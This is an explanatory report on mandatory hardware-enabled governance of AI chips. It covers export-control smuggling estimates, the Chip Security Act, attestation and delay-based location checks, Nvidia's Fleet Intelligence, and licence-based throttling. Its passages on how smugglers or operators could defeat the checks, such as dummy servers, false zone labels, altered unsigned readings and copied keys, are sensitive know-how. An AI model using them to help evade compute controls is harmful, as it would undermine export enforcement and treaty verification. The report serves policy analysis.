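# Mandatory hardware-enabled governance of AI chips and the leverage it gives over users

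## Who would be bound by a mandate on AI chips, and why one is proposed

Hardware-enabled governance uses functions in a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure to let someone other than the chip's user verify or restrict how the chip runs. The chips concerned are AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Some mechanisms let a remote party confirm a chip's identity or rough location, and others would keep the chip from running at full speed without a valid licence.

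US lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory for exported chips, and the Chip Security Act would make exporters responsible for them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has meanwhile told some foreign cloud companies that they must run its verification tool. It is often technically possible for a company to refuse such a demand, but the consequences depend on what else the company needs from whoever is asking.

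### From designer to tenant

The designer of an AI chip decides what functions are built into it, and a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan makes it. The designer keeps some control over the chip after it is sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has keys fused into it at the factory and checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. The buyer owns the hardware but cannot freely rewrite its firmware, and depends on Nvidia for updates and for the next generation of chips.

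Server makers, such as the US company Super Micro, build the chips into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors. Controls at this stage consist largely of paperwork. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections, but the checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell.

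The operator is the company that owns or runs the servers. It keeps them in its building, installs the software and decides who may log in. Many operators are cloud providers, and those that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. Their customers are the tenants, who never hold the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained the use of 2,300 Nvidia GPUs run by a company in Jakarta. An operator can read a tenant's chip-hours, power draw and network use from its ordinary billing systems, and it can close the account. The tenant has no say over the firmware or the checks the operator has agreed to.

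The Chip Security Act would legally bind those at the top of this chain. But an exporter can hardly verify the location of a server in Jakarta without the operator's cooperation, so exporters would probably pass the duty on to operators in their terms of sale, and operators would then pass it on to their customers in their terms of service.

### Smuggling

Most of the pressure for a mandate comes from export controls. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls with few staff. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that once a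 shipment has cleared customs in a third country, a shell company can relabel the chips, send them on to China and disappear.

Recent prosecutions show that existing checks are weak. US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of routing $510 million worth of servers to China, and GZERO Media reports that the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. The main argument for putting the check in hardware is that a key fused into a chip cannot be removed with hot air and a dummy server cannot pass a cryptographic challenge.

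The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain by a factor of about five. The most detailed public estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power counted in H100s) by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number in two ways. First, they added up the public allegations of diversion from the export side, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for claims that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived. They then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion becomes public, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells and added an allowance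 for chips that bypass the vendors, which gave a median of 700,000.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on guesses. The detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured one for chips. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the listed allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. The vendor figures largely follow earlier work from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, whose own estimate for 2024 ranged from 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

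Other evidence also suggests that chips are being smuggled into China, but it does not narrow the range much. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as consistent with smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 million chips of a recent model or 2.1 million of an older one. The higher figure is above the top of Epoch AI's range and the lower is just below the top, before adjusting for the newer chips' greater computing power. SemiAnalysis has not published its method, and the chip counts would be lower if its gigawatt figure includes cooling and other equipment. Even Epoch AI's lower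 bound exceeds the 220,000 to 230,000 GPUs that Tom's Hardware gives for Colossus One, a data centre of the US company xAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, a claim that is now very hard to defend.

It is still unclear whether a mandate is the right response. Industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in July 2025 that tracking requirements might cost too much and still fail to achieve their goal. Transformer also describes a concern that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though Huawei's chips are still less advanced.

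Location checks also miss rented computing power. Export controls long governed where a chip went, not who used it. In Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of a GPU that could sit lawfully in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen logged in. That GPU would pass a location check. Epoch AI's estimate excludes such use. The Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* describes restrictions on data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Russia or Iran. Enforcing these restrictions requires checking who rents the chip as well as the chip itself.

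### Verifying agreements between states

The other, older reason for a mandate is to help verify international agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) breaks verification into steps. The parties first establish where the AI chips are. They then rule out sites that could not support a large run, and account for chip-hours at the remaining sites until too few are unaccounted for to hide a violation. Chips that attest to their location, or that let an inspector confirm a workload without seeing its contents, would make this process less intrusive.

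They would also have to withstand a much stronger opponent than a smuggler, who wants to resell a working chip. A government that cheats on a treaty has the chips in its own buildings and can have a laboratory try to extract their keys. Scher and Thiergart think that human inspectors could do part of the verification immediately, by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. So the treaty argument does not strictly require a hardware mandate today, but it is a reason to start early, because functions that designers leave out of this year's chips will be missing from data centres for years.

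The idea of building a check into the chip entered the debate as a response to this treaty problem. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed firmware that would periodically save a copy of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of them and store the fingerprint for a verifier. By Ansari's account, inspectors would then use logs from a sample of chips to check what the chips had been training. A 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

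Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described more forceful designs the same year. In one, a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. In another, chips can exchange data at high speed only within a pre-approved group. The change matters for anyone who might want to refuse, because an expired licence slows the chip at once, before anyone has heard the operator's side, whereas Shavit's scheme leaves a record for an inspector to read later, and a dispute can follow.

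### What is ready to use

Ansari surveyed the proposals published between 2022 and 2026, merged overlapping ones to get 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-point scale adapted from engineering readiness levels. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. The table shows a selection. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

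| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, cloud access control, export controls, reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, location checks in software, chip registries, remote attestation on existing commercial chips |
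| Requires R&D | Plausible, without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches, licences enforced in hardware |
| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, networking limits built into chips |

The top row consists almost entirely of monitoring and administrative control. The mechanisms an arms-control treaty would most need, including on-chip metering and off-switches, are two rows further down. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature, made without an expert panel, and at least one is already dated. Ansari rated software location checks near-term in April 2026. By December, Nvidia claimed that its verification tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines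 attached*. That deployment is real but small, given that Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025.

For a user who is thinking of refusing, the top row matters more than the off-switch. Even without new chips, an operator can already suspend a tenant's account, and the US government can already stop a shipment.

### What "mandatory" can mean

People who call for mandatory checks may want to require that the chip include the function, that somebody switch it on, or that its result go to someone else.

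Nvidia's location check relies on security features built into its latest GPUs. Buyers could not order the chips without those features, but they could leave them unused without penalty. In TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the check was still a planned software update that customers could install or ignore. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the Chip Security Act, complains that the service exists but nobody has to use it.

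On 1 December 2026, news outlets reported that Nvidia would require neoclouds outside the United States to deploy Fleet Intelligence, and so to have the check switched on. The tool is software that runs on the operator's own servers, so an operator could still decline to install it. Declining would breach Nvidia's condition, but the operator's chips would run as before. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what penalty would follow.

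The new requirement also obliges operators to show the readings to an outsider. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* describes the purpose of Fleet Intelligence as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. An operator that runs the software only to keep an inventory of its machines, and withholds the readings, has therefore not complied, and the gap in the record may itself prompt an inspection.

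A duty to show a result need not involve the chip at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which periodic on-site audits can count as a "chip security mechanism". Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the quoted wording is plain enough. If it survives into the final act, and if the Commerce Department accepts audits as sufficient, an exporter could comply through audits alone, and an operator with no objection to software might refuse to admit the auditors.

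### What refusal can cost

The mildest consequence of refusing a check is *feature loss*, where the user loses only the functions that depend on that check. For example, an operator that doesn't install Fleet Intelligence can't use it to monitor the health and inventory of its GPUs, but the GPUs still run.

*Market exclusion* is the loss of customers, or of the ability to rent computing power, because a check was refused or failed. A tenant could simply have its account closed, and a neocloud would lose customers who want verified chips.

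*Supply exclusion* cuts a user off from new chips, spare parts, updates or support. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, which gave it priority access to the newest technology. Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, and Washington has since added it to a trade blacklist, GZERO Media reports. The cause was suspected diversion, not a refused check, so the case shows how severe the sanction is but offers little evidence of when Nvidia would use it against a company that merely declined to be monitored. But Nvidia now requires its partners to join Fleet Intelligence if they want to keep official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. A neocloud that refused would keep the chips it has but could lose priority access to new ones.

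## How a chip proves its identity and its location

Nvidia's verification tool and most proposals for a mandate use two procedures. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party, the verifier, a signed statement of its identity and the state of its firmware. In delay-based location verification, the verifier times the chip's reply to a signal and works out how far away the chip could be. Without attestation, the timing is of little use, because any computer near the verifier could reply in the chip's place.

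### Remote attestation

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which also secure most traffic on the web. A signer holds a long secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot work out the private key.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each AI chip its own private key by burning the key, or a secret number from which the chip derives it, into tiny fuses that nobody can reset. The designer then issues a certificate, a short file that identifies the matching public key as belonging to a genuine chip. Software can request a signature from the chip, but the chip is designed so that software cannot read the private key.

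When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program in permanent memory, which even the designer cannot change after manufacture. This program checks the designer's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the next. This process, called verified boot, blocks firmware that the designer never signed, but it may allow an old version that the designer signed before finding a fault in it.

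So the chip also records what it has loaded. It computes a hash of each piece of firmware and of important settings. A hash is a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The chip stores these hashes, called *measurements*, where later software cannot overwrite them.

To examine the chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, or nonce. The chip joins the nonce *n* to its measurements *m* and signs the two together with its private key *k*:

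report = (*n*, *m*, Sign_k(*n*, *m*))

The nonce prevents an operator from saving one good report, selling the chip and sending the same report every day. An old report fails because it contains an old nonce. A 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so the verifier is extremely unlikely to repeat one by chance.

The verifier still has to establish that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's certificate carries a signature from an intermediate certificate, which carries one from the designer's root certificate. The verifier already holds the root certificate and follows the signatures up to it. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. It also checks whether the designer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for example because someone has extracted a key.

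Whoever controls revocation and the reference values has considerable power over an operator. A chip with a revoked certificate computes as fast as before, but it fails every later check, and its owner cannot give it a new key. If the designer removes an old firmware version from the approved list, even an untampered chip running that version will fail until its operator installs the update. An operator that has lost access to updates could therefore become unable to pass checks.

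### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine chip, or at least something holding its private key, answered the challenge, and that its firmware matched an approved version at that moment. The verifier has to repeat the check to know whether either is still true a week later.

Chip designers developed GPU attestation mainly for confidential computing, a set of features that protects a tenant's data from the operator while the chip processes it. Before sending any data, the tenant asks for a report confirming that the chip is genuine and the protection is on. The operator wants the chip to pass in order to keep the customer. But when a government uses the same reports to enforce export controls, some operators will want to deceive the verifier, and all of them have physical access to their chips.

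*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides export checks by what they verify: the location of the chip, the identity of whoever acquires or uses it, and the purpose of the computation. Attestation alone verifies none of these. Timing the chip's reply adds a check on its location. Attestation doesn't identify the tenant, because the key belongs to the chip and is the same whoever logs in. It also doesn't reveal the purpose of the computation, because the firmware hashes are the same whether a customer trains a language model or runs a weather forecast.

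A GPU in Malaysia would pass both attestation and a location check even if a customer in Shenzhen were renting it. Location is therefore weaker evidence of who benefits from a chip, though this matters less for finding chips that smugglers have moved.

Chips could in principle also report something about their workload. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data traffic. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed metering methods against an owner who wants to cheat.

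A verifier also cannot tell whether a chip that sends no report has been smuggled, has broken down, or is in storage as a spare. It needs a list of the chips that should report and someone to look for those that do not.

### Distance from signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a reply takes sets an upper limit on distance. If *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the signed reply, and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, then the distance *d* satisfies

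*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore, whose position the verifier knows, challenges a chip and receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds. Researchers call such a server a landmark. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 500 km of the landmark. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit is 750 km. The 500 km limit suits ordinary internet traffic, but the 750 km limit is safer against someone who could build a faster route by radio, because radio signals travel through air at nearly the vacuum speed.

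The choice matters near the limit. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the table shows which replies to a Singapore landmark would rule out Hainan as the chip's location.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
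| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only over a route faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The measured time includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km at fibre speed to the limit on the chip's distance. Subtracting a typical signing time is risky. If the verifier deducts 3 ms and somebody finds a way to sign in 1 ms, the chip could be 200 km further away than the verifier believes. Counting the whole delay as travel time is safer but gives a looser limit.

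Real networks loosen the distance bound further because cables take detours and routers hold data in queues. A chip is usually much closer than its reply time would allow. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply still proves that it is near. If the reply is slow, the chip may be far away or the network may just be congested.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics permits. Dorsey sees this asymmetry as the method's main strength, because interference widens the area in which the chip might be and attracts attention. But network congestion also widens the area, so an honest operator in Johor with a poor connection and a smuggler on Hainan could both return a reply after 30 ms.

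Repeated tests help to distinguish delay caused by distance from delay caused by congestion, because only congestion varies. The verifier can send a thousand challenges over a week and keep only the shortest time. One quick reply is enough to clear the chip. If the shortest time is still 30 ms, the operator has to explain the delay, but the cause may be as ordinary as an internet provider that routes traffic through another country. A second landmark or a visit would have to confirm where the chip is, and the operator may have lost customers or deliveries by then.

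Several landmarks can narrow the area down, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. One nearby landmark is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but this is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China at the nearest point, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip is not across the border, and producing the signature alone may take longer than that.

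### Other ways to find a chip

Chips could also be located by satellite, as phones are, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons against it: GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and an operator could feed the receiver a false signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, concludes that delay-based checks are less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. That suits export controls, where the usual question is which country a chip is in.

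Internet addresses are easier still to check, but they don't reliably show where a chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported that it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet at addresses registered to China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) counts 374 chips of the restricted Blackwell generation among them, including 32 of the B300 model. Lava warned that the addresses were not conclusive, because an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. A smuggler in China could likewise route traffic through an address in Malaysia. Rerouting can't fool a timing check in this way, because the detour slows the reply.

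Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the broadest comparison so far of ways to check a chip's location. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They compared inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory management tools, and three kinds of remote geolocation: GPS, delay measurements, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

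The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two surviving methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect in each. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements, and it would take a large error in the assumptions to reverse that result. But any such simulation depends on assumptions about how many chips smugglers divert and how often they would defeat a check, which nobody has observed. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter, and that delay measurements have serious limitations.

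The researchers recommend using inspections to follow up on what the remote checks find. They also want BIS to accept any method that meets the four criteria, at least at first. This flexibility seems sensible, since engineers consulted for Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* doubt that a single method would suit every kind of chip. For instance, a company that keeps its cluster off the internet for security cannot respond to a landmark and would have to let inspectors in.

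### Tests and costs

There is some evidence that delay checks work on chips already in use. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which needed no new circuitry. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that lets anyone run programs on Google's servers, so a verifier may be able to rent landmarks instead of building them. But a demonstration on a willing owner's chips cannot show how often the check would wrongly flag honest operators across the world's networks, or how well it would withstand a determined cheat.

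The costs look modest. Brass and Aarne estimated in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that a delay-based scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS has also estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above the 2024 figure, but even the top of that range is about a fortieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

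Staff may cost more than servers. Someone has to contact the operators of chips that fail the check, read their explanations and sometimes fly out to count machines. BIS would have to do much of this work, but it is already short of staff and, according to IAPS, has outdated technology.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports would make compliance easier, because an owner could show that its chips had not gone to a restricted buyer. An operator in Malaysia that now answers questionnaires and receives inspectors might prefer to answer a ping. How much effort this saves would depend on whether the authorities accept the ping as a substitute or require it in addition to the existing checks.

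### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor power use, temperature and faults across their GPUs. In the announcement, Nvidia did not mention attestation and denied that its GPUs contain any hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, by which time it had added attestation to the service. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) covered the release on 13 May. The service is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants. Nvidia developed it with feedback from early users such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

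An operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server. The agent collects readings and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia, the agent is read-only and cannot change the server's configuration. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so an operator can check what data the agent sends. But the operator must trust Nvidia's account of what happens to the data afterwards.

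The readings cover utilisation, memory bandwidth, power, temperature, hardware errors, driver and firmware versions, and the GPUs' links to each other and to the wider network. Nvidia uses anonymised fault signals from all its customers to learn to predict failures. It describes the data as machine telemetry, and nothing in its description suggests that the agent reads a tenant's models, data or prompts.

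Telemetry can still reveal something about the workload. Ansari reports that researchers have trained classifiers on records from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supercomputer, and that these recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers used power consumption, network bandwidth, processor utilisation and memory bandwidth, all of which overlap with what Fleet Intelligence collects. Nobody has systematically tested them on workloads that a user has disguised, and there is no sign that Nvidia runs such a classifier. But these readings do go to Nvidia, which matters to any operator that promises its tenants complete secrecy about how they use their chips.

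To attest a GPU, the agent obtains measurements from it while the server is running. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia's root, and the agent forwards them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates alongside each version of the GPU's start-up firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and the operator can download the results. Because Nvidia certifies the keys, sets the reference values and delivers the verdict, an operator that disputes a fail has no independent verifier within the service.

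Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and new Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, but attestation works only on the last two. This leaves out the H100, a Hopper chip that researchers have used to demonstrate a location check. Nvidia may close this gap, which reflects only what it supports today, since TRT World reported that it was exploring ways to bring its location feature to Hopper and the older Ampere chips. Until then, an operator can install Fleet Intelligence on every server it owns and still have no attestation for many export-controlled chips.

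It is less clear how well Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Its dashboard sorts servers into compute zones, which Nvidia defines as groups of servers that the customer has enrolled in the same place. A zone label therefore records what the operator entered, and a smuggler could enter a false location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* nonetheless concludes from the zones that the software can detect where the hardware is.

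Timing would be better evidence of a chip's location. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official told reporters that the location feature estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on the technology site The Register, also lists network delay among the data that the agent collects. According to CafeF, the chip signs all the readings, but Nvidia's own account mentions a signature only for the firmware measurements. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, so the operator could alter an unsigned delay reading before it leaves the building. The operator could not, however, shorten the delay that a landmark measures for itself.

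CafeF adds that Nvidia and BIS inspectors can use the readings to confirm that chips are still in the data centre named on the export licence. Delay measurements alone cannot show this. At the speed of signals in fibre, even a reply within half a millisecond only places the chip somewhere in a circle 50 km in radius, which can contain many data centres. The readings could help show that the chips have not moved if combined with other evidence, such as an inventory in which the same machines keep appearing side by side.

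By November 2026, Bill Foster, a member of Congress who helped introduce the Chip Security Act in the House, had said that Nvidia told him privately it could locate its AI chips, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog. This doesn't strictly contradict Nvidia's public denial of hardware tracking technology, because a chip can sign a reply to a timed challenge without a dedicated tracking component. Still, a customer who had read the denial might reasonably feel misled.

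Tom's Hardware points out that even if location readings showed smuggled GPUs in China, Nvidia could not switch them off, though it could try to trace how they got there.

### The dispute over scale

Critics of a mandate argue that methods that work in a demonstration may fail across millions of chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 critique of the Chip Security Act, calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in opaque facilities, and interpreting their positions would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The semiconductor industry's trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, has tried to rebut that demand.

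Part of this criticism is aimed at continuous tracking, which few supporters propose and delay checks do not do. A check once a day or once a month would be enough to detect that a cluster had left the country, and a few hundred landmarks are a small network for the companies involved. The reach that Nvidia claims for Fleet Intelligence also suggests that a chip designer can deploy such software widely, and Nvidia made the service generally available about five months after announcing it.

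A related worry was that the version of the act Congress considered in 2025 gave companies 180 days, while major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, answered that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. AI Frontiers likewise considered a firmware update enough. Nvidia's progress in 2026 supports their view for attestation on its newest chips.

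False alarms remain a serious problem, and supporters have no data on them. Nvidia has published how many GPUs its tool covers, but not how often honest operators would fail a location check. If one chip in a thousand failed a weekly check for innocent reasons, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms a week. The trade associations are right that nobody has measured the false alarm rate on a global scale. This is a good argument for a trial period without penalties for failed checks, but a weaker one for delaying the checks altogether, because only deployment will produce the data.

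### The dispute over security

A location check can be trusted only if the key that signs the reply stays inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a fast reply would show where the copy was, and the chip could be anywhere. Aarne and colleagues warned in a 2024 CNAS report that designers of commercial security features do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which call for different levels of protection. A neocloud that wants to remain an Nvidia partner has little reason to attack its own chips, unlike a government cheating on a treaty.

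One possible remedy is to recognise the chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, developed a way to turn these differences into a fingerprint. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A usable system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model and keep recognising them as they age.

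Most supporters concede that current checks are imperfect but argue that they are still worth having. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software or firmware checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but calls them a powerful and cheap deterrent, especially against large data-centre projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) also urges Congress to rely on existing location technology, although GeoComply sells location checks and would benefit from a mandate.

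The deterrence argument holds if each chip must be defeated separately. If an attacker has to open every chip in a laboratory, the cost grows with the size of the cluster. But a software attack that works on one chip is likely to work on thousands until the designer fixes the flaw. The checks should therefore deter resellers who now use shell companies and false labels, but they are much less certain to deter a well-funded buyer that can look for a software flaw and keep it secret.

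Critics also fear that the checks would create new vulnerabilities. Some compare them with the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with keys that let law enforcement read users' messages. The comparison is poor, because a key that signs statements about a chip doesn't let anyone read the data on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that the act expressly forbids backdoors of this kind.

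There is better evidence for a more ordinary risk, which is that any monitoring software adds code that can contain mistakes and a network connection that an operator can misconfigure. The open monitoring pages that Lava found in October 2026 showed exact GPU models and device identifiers to anyone who looked. According to The Vanguard USA, Lava had also found a serious flaw in the Nvidia tool behind those pages that let an outsider crash the monitoring, and Nvidia has since fixed it. That tool is not Fleet Intelligence, and crashing it did not stop the GPUs. Under a mandate, though, an attacker who disabled an operator's monitoring could make the operator's chips appear to have gone missing.

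Governments abroad also worry about what a trusted location check would make possible later. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors, and Nvidia denies it. A check that only reports a chip's position cannot disable the chip. But Brass and Aarne wrote in the same 2024 IAPS study that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once designers had built the mechanisms to do so.

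## How a chip can be made to need a licence to run

An operating licence would be a signed, limited permission that a chip must hold to run at full performance. The chip would slow down on its own when the licence ran out, so an authority could restrict it simply by not renewing the licence. Attestation, the signed report of a chip's identity and firmware, leaves the chip running even if the verifier finds a problem, so somebody has to act on a bad result.

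An operator that declines to install Fleet Intelligence loses only a dashboard, but one that refuses a licence check loses nearly all of the chip's computing power, because that power depends on the check.

### One licence cycle

In attestation, the verifier sends a fresh random number and the chip signs it. Licensing swaps the roles. The chip generates a random number *n* and stores it. The operator forwards *n* to a licensing authority, along with an attestation report showing that a genuine chip produced it. The authority might be the chip's designer, a government agency such as BIS, or a treaty body. If it approves the request, it picks an allowance *A* and signs both numbers with its private key *K*:

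licence = (*n*, *A*, Sign_K(*n*, *A*))

The chip holds the matching public key in permanent memory. It checks the signature, confirms that *n* is the number it issued, sets a counter to *A* and erases *n*. The operator cannot load the same licence twice, because *n* has been erased. A copy won't work on a second chip either, because that chip will have issued a different number. The licence is a small file that can arrive by email or on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

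Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100, and the authority licenses enough operations for 90 days of constant use. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the allowance is about 7.8 × 10^21 operations. The table shows what happens to the chip when its licence is renewed late.

| Day | Operations left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 × 10^21 | The chip accepts its licence and runs at full speed |
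| 75 | 1.3 × 10^21 | The chip issues a new number and the operator applies for renewal |
| 90 | 0 | No licence has arrived, so the chip drops to 1% of its speed |
| 97 | 7.8 × 10^21 | The new licence arrives and the chip returns to full speed |

In the week without a licence, the chip does less than two hours of normal work. An operator with 10,000 such chips would be left with the computing power of 100, and a training run with 30 days to go would take more than eight years. Even one chip slowed to 1% by a lapsed licence can hold up a large training run until the operator removes it, because such runs split each step across thousands of chips and wait for the slowest.

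A chip that counts operations doesn't need a trustworthy clock. But a 90-day allowance lasts 180 days on a chip that is busy half the time, and a smuggler could keep licensed chips in a warehouse without using up any of their allowance.

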